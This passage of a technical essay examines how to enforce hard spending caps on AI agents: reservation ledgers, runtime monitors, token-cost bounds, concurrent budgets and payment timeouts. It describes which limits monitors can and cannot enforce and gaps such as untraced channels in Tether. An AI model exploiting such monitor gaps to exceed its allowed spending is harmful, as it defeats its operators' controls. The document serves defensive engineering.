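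So the wrapper has to round charges up. If it counts in whole cents, each of these 0.4-cent calls counts as one cent, and a cap of 500 dollars stops the agent after 50,000 calls, when it has spent only 200 dollars. A smaller unit avoids most of this error. Khan's library counts in thousandths of a cent, so 0.4 cents is exactly 400 units. For prices that aren't a whole number of units, rounding up adds less than one unit per call, or less than 10 dollars over a million calls.

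### The period of a cap

Most budgets renew, and the guarantee depends on how. Under a cap of 100 dollars per calendar day, the wrapper sets $S$ back to zero at midnight. An agent can spend 100 dollars at 23:55 and another 100 at 00:05, which makes 200 dollars in ten minutes without breaking the rule. A rolling window closes this gap by limiting every 24-hour stretch, whenever it begins:

$$\sum_{t - 24\text{h} \,<\, t_i \,\le\, t} c_i \;\le\; 100 \qquad \text{for every time } t,$$

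where $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th charge. An agent that spends 100 dollars at 23:55 then has to wait until 23:55 the next day.

Over longer periods, the two rules allow nearly the same total spending. Thirty days that begin at noon touch 31 calendar days, so the calendar rule allows at most 3,100 dollars and the rolling window 3,000. The relative difference is largest over a few minutes, when people have the least time to notice that something is wrong. The rolling window is stricter, but it requires storing the time of each recent charge, while a calendar cap requires only a total.

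The midnight reset should clear $S$ but keep open reservations in $R$. Suppose the wrapper reserves 100 dollars for a booking at 23:50 and the courier charges the money at 00:10. If the wrapper had also cleared $R$ at midnight, the agent could spend another 100 dollars on the new day, bringing that day's total to 200. In a rolling window, the wrapper should count a reservation until it settles, and then count the charge for another 24 hours. The money leaves the account between reservation and settlement, so the ledger includes it for at least 24 hours after it leaves, and spending in any 24-hour period stays within the cap.

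The time must come from a clock that the model can't influence, and Ray's example specifies a trusted one. Proofs often leave out renewal. Shivakumar and colleagues studied a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised its free allowance from five messages per window to ten. Their checker certified the increase. But Dyad's windows expire, and Dyad refunds failed messages. Their model of Dyad has no timed reset and counts failed attempts against the allowance, so the result covers only successful messages within one fresh window.

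### Which limits a monitor can enforce

Programs can't enforce every rule that people can write down. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before a step that would break a rule. The decision to halt can depend only on the steps so far, so a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired later. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. A spending cap is one, because the violation is the first charge that takes the total past $B$, and no later charge brings the total down again.

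Some safety properties can't be enforced in practice. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives an exact test for which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only accept a step or halt the program. The rule must be a safety property, a program that does nothing must satisfy it, and a computer must be able to decide whether any given finite run satisfies it. A spending cap meets all three conditions, since a program that does nothing spends nothing and checking a run takes only addition and a comparison.

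Schneider adds that the monitor must be able to stop the violating step, and it can't stop time. A monitor therefore can't enforce a ten-second limit on waiting for a resource by halting the program, even though that limit is a safety property. A renewable budget doesn't have this problem, because the passage of time only frees money. Bills are harder to handle. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. The wrapper can prevent a booking, but it can only observe the price once the courier has the parcels, so the decision has to be based on the reservation.

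Several of Schneider's monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so the shop can add a weekly cap or a limit per customer without changing the daily one. When the shop uses reservations, each one must be valid on every ledger before any ledger changes. Agenra does this with two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application. It reserves tentatively on both and discards all the reservations if either list doesn't allow them.

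Such a monitor can't make something happen. In one of Schneider's examples, after a customer pays, the monitor blocks the seller from doing anything except delivering, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, the wrapper can limit what the assistant spends on couriers but can't ensure that anybody collects the parcels.

Ligatti and colleagues show that monitors can enforce more if they can also hold back actions and insert their own. They call these monitors *edit automata*. An edit automaton can simulate a series of steps and release them only once the series is complete and valid, much as a database handles a transaction. This fails when a step needs a reply from the outside world. For example, a monitor can't hold back an email until it has received the answer. Ray similarly proves that no check before the action can ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation.

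Sistla and colleagues recover some of this power for agents that work on a computer. Their system, Tether, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds outgoing network requests at a proxy, and keeps the changes only if the rules allow everything the command did. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The results exclude attacks through channels it doesn't trace, such as database queries, and attacks that break no rule about files or networks. Money is harder to handle this way than files, because a bank transfer can't be tried on a disposable copy first.

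Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that it lets no violation through, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves valid behaviour alone. A wrapper that refused everything would be sound but useless. The reservation ledger is sound, but it's fully transparent only when costs are known in advance. In the example with 500 dollars, the wrapper refused a request for 60 while a booking of up to 300 was open. If that booking ends up costing 280, all three purchases would have totalled 490, so the refusal was unnecessary, but the final cost wasn't known when the wrapper refused the request. This problem doesn't arise when the assistant refunds an order at its listed price, because the reservation equals the charge.

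The wrapper also cannot guarantee that every reservation settles. When there is more than one resource, even edit automata cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and a reservation is such a resource. If the courier company never sends a bill, the money stays locked, so the cap holds but the usable budget shrinks.

### Earlier checks around learned controllers

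Researchers put verified checks around learned systems before language models could use tools. One such check, called a *shield*, sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls, such as a robot, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Ray describes the checks on today's agents as shields in the same tradition, but notes that the older ones assumed a finite model of the surroundings and exact knowledge of whether a state is safe. A budget comes close to meeting those assumptions because only the wrapper can change the ledger, while a robot's shield has to predict how physics will change the robot's position.

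*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates run-time monitors as the most practical way to make agents safer, but finds that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. The ledger's guarantee, however, covers runs of any length, because its two totals and table of open reservations contain all the history that affects the cap.

Other work covers cases where the model of the surroundings is wrong. ModelPlex, by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes a verified mathematical model of a physical system, such as a car and its brakes, and generates checks that compare the real system's behaviour with the model. If they disagree, the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller can take over. Nathan Fulton and Platzer built on this in 2018 with *justified speculative control*, which restricts a learning controller to actions the proof covers until observations stop matching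 the model, after which it may also try others.

The ledger can make the same kind of comparison. Its proof about real money assumes that no charge exceeds its reservation, and `settle` raises an alarm when one does. By then the money has been spent, and refusing to record the charge won't recover it. Speculation would be a poor response, since every further purchase relies on the same kind of estimate. The wrapper should stop accepting requests until somebody has entered the true charge and found out why the maximum was wrong.

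## Measuring what each call costs

The ledger caps real spending only if no action costs more than the amount reserved for it. A token sale avoids this problem because the buyer's deposit has already arrived when the contract calculates a refund. But each turn of an agent's loop is a paid request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the price depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows until it stops.

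These companies usually charge one price per input token and a higher one per output token. If $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices, a call costs

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}.$$

### Checking after the call or before it

A counter that adds each call's cost only after the call returns lets one call too many through, as in Khan's test. If the cap is 5 dollars and the agent has spent 4.99, the next call still goes ahead, so an agent that makes one call at a time can exceed the cap by almost the full cost of a call. This excess is negligible if a call costs a cent and the cap is 500 dollars, but it matters a lot if the cap covers one small task or the call includes a long document.

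To reserve money beforehand, the wrapper needs a maximum price. It has the prompt, and it can set an output limit, a number $M$ in the request that tells the provider to stop the model after $M$ tokens. With a safe overestimate $E$ of the input tokens, the reservation is

$$r = p_{\text{in}}\,E + p_{\text{out}}\,M.$$

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens, output costs $15 per million, and the prompt is 8,000 bytes long. A token normally covers at least one byte of text, so 8,000 tokens is a safe upper estimate for the prompt. With an output limit of 1,000 tokens, the wrapper reserves 2.4 cents for the input and 1.5 cents for the output, a total of 3.9 cents. English averages roughly four bytes per token, so the prompt probably contains about 2,000 tokens. If the answer takes 400 tokens, the call costs 1.2 cents and the remaining 2.7 cents are returned at settlement.

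When only 3 cents remain, the wrapper can refuse this call or shorten it. *MeterRouter* (2026), a system that distributes work among several models, shortens the call by converting the remaining money into an output limit. After 2.4 cents for the prompt, the remaining 0.6 cents pays for 400 tokens of output. The system also rules out any model that couldn't produce a set minimum of output for that money. Its cap is still conditional because it relies on an estimate of the input charge.

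Microsoft's TokenOps software makes a similar check, and shortens a call or halts the run if the worst case wouldn't fit the budget. In a 2026 post, Microsoft compared runs under TokenOps with runs without controls. Over 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. TokenOps also switches to cheaper models and interrupts loops, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the worst-case check.

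### Sixty-three overruns

Khan's *Token Budgets*, the source of the Rust library described earlier, also catalogues overruns. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 met the criteria. These were 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

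A single user reported the largest loss, about 2,150 dollars. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent 235 dollars in four days when the tool kept compacting its conversation history in a loop. The biggest group of reports, 27 of the 110, concerns agents that kept retrying something. A second person classified the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed closely on each report's type but only moderately on what had caused the overrun, so the group sizes are rough.

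The catalogue shows that overruns recur across projects built by different teams, but Khan acknowledges that it can't show how common they are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had a budget option or a complaint about runaway costs, then searched them for more complaints. Khan had no count of the runs that went well, so the 63 overruns could have come from ten thousand runs or a billion. Khan also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found similar reports in 12 of them, but only one person labelled those reports, mostly from the title and first comment.

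Khan adds that nothing in the catalogue stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence against existing safeguards, because people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

### Four assumptions about the provider

Khan proves that total charges stay within the cap if four things are true, apart from the limit on the size of integers:

1. **Sound estimate.** The wrapper's estimate of the input is never lower than the number of input tokens on the bill.
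2. **Respected output limit.** The provider never bills for more output tokens than the limit in the request.
3. **Truthful usage reports.** The cost that the wrapper uses at settlement is never lower than the amount the provider bills.
4. **Stable prices.** The provider charges the rates that the wrapper used for the reservation.

The estimate, the output limit and the prices together guarantee that no call costs more than its reservation:

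$$c = p_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}} \;\le\; p_{\text{in}}\,E + p_{\text{out}}\,M = r.$$

Usage reports need to be truthful only because settlement returns the unused part of each reservation to the budget. If the wrapper treated every reservation as fully spent, the cap would hold even if every report were false. But in the example above, it would use 3.9 cents of budget for every 1.2 cents of real cost.

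These are assumptions about other companies' behaviour, so verifying the wrapper's code can't establish them. (Khan also leaves open whether the compiled program keeps the guarantee.) The assumption about the estimate is the easiest to test. Khan compared the estimate with Anthropic's token counter on 243 prompts, and the estimate was never too low. But a provider can add text after the prompt leaves the wrapper. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, the company includes a special system prompt whenever the model's thinking feature is active. Khan's default estimate for Anthropic's models is twice the byte count, which leaves room for such additions.

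### What the experiments measured

Khan compared several kinds of limit under a cap of 0.54 cents, on a task in which the agent keeps retrying after an error. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, can each limit the number of steps. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the cap, over ten runs for nearly every entry.

| Limit | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
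|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback, checks after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy, checks after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's Rust library | 12% | 0% | 34% |
| Khan's Python simulation, coarser estimate | 70% | 168% | 153% |

Step counters don't limit spending, but Khan includes them because the catalogue shows people using them as if they did. The same five iterations in CrewAI cost 80% of the cap with one model and almost 14 times the cap with another. The two tools that check spending after each call stay much closer to the cap, but still exceed it with every model.

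The Rust library's 0% needs some care because the library refused to start with Claude, where its reservation for the first call already exceeded the cap. In separate runs without a limit, the same model finished on its own after spending 66% of the cap, so the refusal may have been unnecessary. Khan's Python simulation, which reserved money in the same way but estimated costs more crudely, went over the cap with two of the three models. The quality of the estimates therefore mattered a great deal, which is why the four-line Python counter could match the library once it used the same estimates. The typed budget object becomes useful when several agents share a budget.

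Most of these runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time. The 160 runs mentioned earlier are better evidence because Khan used two models and varied the temperature from 0 to 1. Khan reports no false refusals in those runs. But the tests covered only retry loops, and none involved long documents or images.

### The price of caution

Khan's simple estimate typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls accounts for much of the excess. An adaptive version lowers the median to 2.1. Running the provider's tokenizer before each call gives a reservation within about 10% of the true cost, but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. This estimate can also be wrong if the provider changes its tokenizer.

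For an agent that makes one call at a time, even a sixfold reservation wastes little, because settlement returns the excess before the next call. The wrapper refuses a call only when

$$r > B - S,$$

so the money left over is always less than one reservation. Khan ran 40 small tasks through an existing agent framework under a 5-cent cap. The wrapper approved 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents, where all 40 would have cost about 7.3. The approved tasks averaged 0.18 cents, and reservations were about 5.6 times as large, so the next one would have needed roughly 1.04 cents when only 0.96 remained.

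Over-reservation is a bigger problem when the cap is smaller than a single reservation, as with Claude in the table, or when an action takes days to settle.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Reasoning models produce intermediate text before they answer, and providers bill it as output even if the customer never sees it. Khan concludes that this breaks the assumption about output limits, because hidden tokens don't count toward the limit. If so, a call limited to 1,000 tokens could generate another 20,000 hidden ones. At 15 dollars per million, they would add 30 cents to a call for which only 3.9 cents had been reserved.

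The providers' current documentation contradicts this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes `max_output_tokens` as a limit on reasoning and visible tokens together, and Anthropic calls `max_tokens` a hard cap on thinking and text combined. A counter based on the visible answer still misses the hidden tokens. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty of OpenAI explained that before the o1 models, customers received every token they paid for. A wrapper satisfies Khan's assumption if it sets the combined limit and reserves enough to pay for all of it, provided the billed tokens also stay within that limit.

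But this makes reservations much larger. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At the same price, that means reserving 37.5 cents for each call's output, even if the answer is one word. With a lower limit, the model may use up all its tokens on reasoning, leaving the customer to pay for a call that returns no answer.

Other controls that resemble limits aren't strict enough to base a reservation on. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the provider's separate thinking budget "a target rather than a strict cap", although Khan recommends it as an enforced cap. The setting for the model's effort is also only guidance.

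Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget for a whole task, which can span many requests. The model receives a countdown of the remaining tokens and paces its work to fit, but it may go over. The budget also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, while the customer resends the conversation with every request and pays for it again, sometimes at a discount. In Anthropic's three-request example, 19,000 tokens count against the budget, but the requests contain about 20,800 input tokens in total and the model generates another 15,000.

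A reservation based on past usage can also go out of date. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that customers who move from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to certain newer models will start paying for thinking tokens even if their requests stay the same. A reservation based on the output limit would still cover those tokens.

### When the token count is wrong

Khan found four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in a single agent framework. To test how underreported usage affects a cap, Khan simulated sessions under a 2-cent cap, using the reservations and costs of 1,000 real calls. Each false report made settlement return money that the agent had already spent. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and the average excess across all sessions was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%.

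Correcting the ledger against the real bill after every three calls reduced the average excess in the second case to 23%. This requires a bill that is never more than three calls old, but cloud bills can be hours behind. A missing report is easier to handle than a false one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, counts the full reservation as used when a call's usage is unknown. However, its counters track tokens and other resources, not what the provider bills.

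Providers can also count too many tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which a provider could bill as seven tokens when the model had produced four. The text looks the same either way. The paper proposes that a trusted third party audit providers' reports. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found ways around three auditing methods, in one case inflating the reported count by an average of 1,469% without detection.

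The cap still holds if the provider overcounts, as long as the billed count stays within the output limit. The shop gets less for its money, but the reservation still covers the charge.

Users reported this in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from July 2026. One user set an output limit of 4,096 tokens for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models stopped at 4,096 reasoning tokens, but the usage record for GPT-5.6 Sol showed 18,586 output tokens. The charges were 12.3 cents for GPT-5.5 and 55.8 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another user found that 31 of 710 calls had recorded usage above their limit, and that the billing page matched the inflated counts. In the thread, OpenAI's support staff escalated the reports but did not confirm an error.

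If the users are right, OpenAI limited what the model generated but not what OpenAI billed, and Khan's theorem holds only if the bill is limited. The check in `settle` would have caught the first charge over the limit. A wrapper that stopped at that point would have exceeded its reservation by about 43 cents.

### Purchases that cost more than the quoted price

When the assistant buys something with a card, the merchant first asks for authorisation, which puts a hold on the money, and later *captures* the payment, which collects it. Stripe, a payment company, lets businesses issue cards with spending limits, but its *Issuing transactions* explains that these limits apply only at authorisation. Capture usually follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Stripe's *Spending controls* warns that tips and fees posted later can take a card past its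 limit.

Even a card loaded with only 500 dollars can still be overspent. According to Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, merchants can sometimes capture a payment after it has been declined or without asking for authorisation, which can push the card's balance below zero. The company can dispute the charge, but only after the money has gone.

If the excess has a known maximum, the wrapper can allow for it. When no charge exceeds the amount in the ledger by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$,

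$$c_i \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{c}_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i c_i \le (1+\varepsilon)\,B.$$

By default, a seller who uses PayPal can collect up to 115% of the order amount, according to PayPal's explanation of the error *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED*. To keep real spending under 500 dollars, the wrapper would have to cap orders at about 434 dollars. Even that cap might not be enough, because sellers can ask PayPal for a higher limit. In countries under the European payment rules known as PSD2, sellers can't collect more than the buyer authorised.

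Exchange rates have no such maximum. If the wrapper reserves 110 dollars for a 100-euro order and the euro rises from 1.10 to 1.13 dollars before capture, the charge is 113 dollars. The shop can avoid the problem by holding euros and keeping a separate euro cap.

A 20-dollar monthly subscription costs 240 dollars over a year, though its first payment looks like a one-time purchase. The wrapper should reserve every payment the shop is committed to, or use a means of payment that expires. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a protocol, ACP, whose payment tokens are valid only for a given amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and period. An expired token can't pay for a renewal, but the shop may still owe the money.

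Cloud bills arrive late, but the wrapper doesn't need to wait for them if it controls what determines the price. For a server that costs 2 dollars an hour, it can reserve 48 dollars and have ordinary code shut the server down after 24 hours. It can't do the same for a public download link when the price depends on how many people use it.

### Who can refuse an excessive charge

A maximum is firmest when the payment system rejects anything above it. One example is x402, a protocol through which software pays for web requests, often in digital tokens tied to the dollar. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes a scheme called `upto`, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual usage. Polygon's *Per inference billing* applies `upto` to a model call, with a maximum of 5 cents for up to 4,096 output tokens. Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* requires the final amount not to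 exceed the authorised maximum and the payment to go through Permit2, a smart contract for spending permissions. The payment system therefore checks `c <= r` before the payment instead of after it.

The seller still decides how much to charge, up to that maximum. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that x402 relies on the seller's own accounting, doesn't hold back the buyer's money if the seller fails to deliver, and treats any refund as a separate payment. A dishonest seller could charge the full 5 cents every time but couldn't exceed the buyer's cap.

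A hard cap is possible when the shop sends a fixed amount itself, as with refunds to customers, or when the payment system enforces the buyer's maximum. Model calls under an ordinary account come close, because the output limit gives the wrapper a definite maximum, but the cap holds only if the provider bills as documented. The wrapper can only estimate the cost of card payments with later tips or fees, purchases in a foreign currency, and cloud services with usage outside its control. For these, the shop needs to set its cap some margin below the amount it can afford to lose.

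## Shared budgets, retries and refunds after failure

The proof of the ledger assumes that the wrapper finishes one operation before it starts the next. But an agent can send several requests at once, and several agents can share a budget. Peng and Wu (2026) show in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* how a correct check can fail in these cases. A team may transfer at most 10 credits a day and has already used 9. Two of its agents each request a transfer of 1 credit at the same moment. The system approves one request because 9 + 1 is within the limit. Before that transfer goes through, the system checks the other request against the same total of 9 and approves it too. Both transfers go ahead, bringing the day's total to 11 credits.

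The two transfers come from different accounts, so a database that detects only simultaneous changes to the same account finds no conflict. The conflict is in the team's running total, which both checks read and both transfers change. Peng and Wu call it *stale authorization* when the system acts on an approval after the numbers it was based on have changed.

### When overlapping requests are safe

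Peng and Wu's correctness condition, *policy-state serializability*, asks whether the same outcome could have come from handling the requests one at a time. There must be some order of the requests in which:

- a request that finished before another one began also comes before it in the order;
- each decision is the one the rules give for the state just before that request;
- each approved action takes effect at its place in the order, and refused actions have no effect;
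- the actions and the final state are the same as in the real run.

If $S_i$ is the state before request $q_i$, and $E$ is the effect of an approved action, the order has to satisfy

$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, q_i) & \text{if the rules allow } q_i \text{ in state } S_i,\\ S_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, whichever transfer comes first brings the total to 10, so the rules block the other. No order approves both, so the run that ended at 11 credits violates the condition. The induction behind the ledger's cap covers every order of operations, so it also covers overlapping requests as long as the outcome matches one of those orders.

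Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, enforces the condition by requiring each rule and action to declare which shared data it uses, such as the research team's budget. Requests that use the same data run one at a time, and all others run in parallel. These declarations are part of the trusted base. The guarantee no longer applies if a declaration omits a budget or if an administrator's script changes the budget directly.

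In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the check used a total that the application had looked up beforehand, about 80 went through on average. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock around every request and a database transaction written by hand for this one rule. MasuGate was faster than the single lock when unrelated teams were busy and each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of work, handling 86 transfers a second compared with 53. With no such work, the single lock was slightly faster.

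Protecting one budget does not protect the others. Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases under Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose built-in cost counter checks and charges in one step. The counter kept every agent within its daily cost limit. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock levels separately from the purchases, and of the 72 purchases it let through on average, about 13 were invalid. MasuGate let through 71, all valid. The simulation sent half of the traffic to one busy team and one popular item, so the share of invalid purchases would be lower in a system with less competition for the same budget and stock.

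The shop's ledger needs much less machinery, because its cap depends on only two totals. If both are in one row of a database, a single conditional update can check the budget and reserve the money:

```
UPDATE ledger
SET    reserved = reserved + :r
WHERE  :r <= cap - settled - reserved;
```

The database locks the row during the update, so a second request waits and then uses the new total. If the update changes no row, the wrapper refuses the request. The new entry in the table of open reservations belongs in the same transaction. The lock lasts only as long as the update. The courier booking, which may take seconds, runs afterward.

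### Approvals that go stale

Human approval lengthens the time between check and action from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the shop's manager has to approve any refund above $200. The assistant requests a $240 refund when it has spent $250 of its $500 daily budget. While the manager is deciding, the assistant pays another customer $40. The manager then approves the $240 refund, which would bring the total to $530.

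The wrapper could check the budget again after the approval, but it would then refuse a refund that the manager had just allowed. It could instead reserve the 240 dollars when the request goes to the manager. It would then refuse the 40-dollar refund, because only 10 dollars are free, and the approved refund would go through.

Peng and Wu compared these options in a test where each approval took one second and other transfers competed for the same budget. Rechecking kept spending within the budget but invalidated every pending approval, because a competing transfer always went through first. Reserving the money preserved every approval, as did locking the whole system, but the lock blocked all other transfers until the approval arrived.

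A reservation for a pending approval can safely expire. If the manager says no, or doesn't answer by the evening, the wrapper can return the 240 dollars, because it never sent the payment.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, each with a share of the budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the shares never add up to more than the parent's budget:

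$$\sum_j b_j \le B.$$

A test of this rule covered 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, another analysed it, and a third wrote a report, and the three shared at most 100,000 tokens. The shares stayed within the parent's budget every time. In one run, however, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

Ye and Tan present this run as evidence that enforcement works, since the monitor did halt a runaway agent. But the agent had already overspent its share by 40%. Their monitor counts tokens only after each call, so it can't block the call that breaks the limit. The rule about shares limits what the parent hands out. Capping what the children spend takes another inequality:

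$$\sum_j c_j \;\le\; \sum_j b_j \;\le\; B,$$

where $c_j$ is what child $j$ actually uses. The left-hand inequality is safe only if every child stays within its share, which requires a reservation before each call. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% of the budget for unexpected costs. Out of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 15,000, and this one agent went over by 16,000.

### A budget that cannot be copied

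Sharing a budget also goes wrong when a program copies it instead of dividing it. In most programming languages, passing a number to three helpers gives each of them the full number. If a parent with 60 cents passes its balance to three helpers, they can spend 180 cents in total.

Khan's Rust library prevents this with an *affine type*, a type whose values a program can use at most once. The library's `split` operation uses up a budget and returns two smaller ones that add up to the original. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or reuses one after splitting or spending it. A program can still discard a budget unused, which only lowers spending.

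Khan tested what this adds by having three helper agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time under a shared cap. Each call normally cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions that reserved money beforehand set aside 31 for each.

| Version | Cap | Calls made | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
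| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In the version without a lock, each helper checks the counter, waits for the model's answer, and then records the cost. While one helper waits, the program switches to the next, so all three helpers see that nothing has been spent. This is the same mistake as in the credit example, though the few lines of Python look correct when read from top to bottom. The other three designs (a lock in Python, a lock in Rust and a split budget) never exceeded the budget. The cost in the last row is only 1 because Khan used a much shorter prompt there.

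The runs of each version were almost identical, so the experiment shows how the fault works but not how often it happens. Khan's catalogue of cost problems contains 11 reports of this general kind. The locked counter protected the budget just as well as the affine type, but a programmer has to remember to use the lock. Khan also translated the faulty version into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

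Splitting the budget can also leave every helper with too little to make a call. With a cap of 60, each helper received 20 but needed to reserve 31. The locked counter let one of them go ahead.

The compiler protects a budget only within the program it compiles. If a helper runs on another computer, its budget has to be sent as a message, which the network can delay, lose or deliver twice.

### Recording the debit before paying

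Smart contracts can make the same mistake without any parallel requests. Suppose a programmer writes the crowdfunding contract's `Claim` function like this:

```
Claim():
  amount := donations[caller]
  if amount = 0: refuse
  pay amount to caller            // this can run the caller's code
  donations[caller] := 0
```

On Ethereum, the caller may be a contract, and paying a contract can run its code. An attacker's contract can respond to the payment by calling `Claim` again. The original call hasn't reached its last line, so the donation is still on record and the contract pays again. If the crowdfunding contract holds 100 coins, a backer who gave 30 can claim three times and collect 90. This is *reentrancy*, which both Ukhanov's launchpad proof and the Coq proof of the crowdfunding contract leave out. In 2016 an attacker used it to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around 50 million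 dollars, from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts.

Swapping the last two lines fixes this. The contract then sets the donation to zero before paying, so a repeated call cannot claim it again. A wrapper needs the same order because one of its tools might start a helper agent, whose requests reach the wrapper while the original call is still running. If the wrapper recorded costs only when a tool returned, it would check those requests against an outdated total. The `reserve` operation avoids this by reducing the free budget before the action starts.

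If the debit comes first and the payment then fails, the debit may need to be reversed. This is easy on Ethereum because the blockchain undoes everything a failed call did and reports the failure. The contract can then safely put the donation back on record. A payment company reached over a network may not answer at all, so the caller may not know whether the payment failed.

### Returning budget after a timeout

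*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what happens if a system treats silence as failure. A coordinator has permission for two paid actions and gives one each to workers A and B.

| Event | Actions still free | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one action each | 2 | 0 |
| B makes a payment | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its action and sends a payment, but no reply arrives | 0 | 1 |
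| The controller gives up on A and refunds its action | 1 | 1 |
| B uses the refunded action | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

Two permitted actions have become three payments. This case is the closest parallel to the token sale, because the system again returns money it had set aside, and the refund satisfies the same bound. A reserved one action and got one back. In terms of the shop's ledger, the controller called `settle` with a charge of zero when the real charge was one. Returning the whole reservation is correct for a charge of zero, and $S + R \le B$ stays true throughout. The theorem limits the refund to the amount reserved, but it can't establish that the action was free.

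A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A's controller has waited for some time $\Delta$ without a reply. The request may have been lost, or it may be sitting in a queue and go through later. The controller has received the same messages in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. A refund is harmless if the request was lost, but it breaks the budget if the payment later goes through. Since Zhu and Wang put no limit on how long the network may delay a message, the argument applies to every value of $\Delta$. In practice a payment is much less likely to be delayed by a week than by a minute, so waiting longer reduces the risk, but it doesn't prove that the budget will hold.

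### Two conservation laws

Zhu and Wang replace the single inequality with two laws. One of them keeps track of the permitted budget:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}.$$

Budget is *in transit* while it moves from one agent to another. It is *reserved* when the system has set it aside for an action it hasn't sent yet, and *quarantined* when the action may have been sent but its result is unknown. *Committed* budget has been spent on a confirmed action, and *forfeited* budget has been permanently written off. Because the law is an equation, the accounts still include money that has become unusable.

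The other law connects the accounts to the outside world. Every real action must match exactly one entry that is quarantined, committed or forfeited, and no entry may cover two actions. Total exposure must also stay within the budget:

$$\sum_{\text{confirmed}} c_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{unresolved}} u_j \;\le\; B,$$

where $c_i$ is an actual charge and $u_j$ is the most that an unresolved action could cost. Forfeited entries count as unresolved.

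The faulty run satisfies the equation, because its accounts end with two committed actions out of two issued, but it violates the other law because it has three payments and only two entries to match them.

To satisfy both laws, the system keeps A's action in quarantine until it has proof of what happened. The proof can be a signed receipt with the final charge, which frees any unused part of the reservation, or a signed statement from the payment service that it never accepted the request and never will. To make that promise, the service sets up a *fence*, which rejects any old request it hasn't already accepted. A fence alone doesn't justify a refund, because a request accepted before the fence was set up may still go through.

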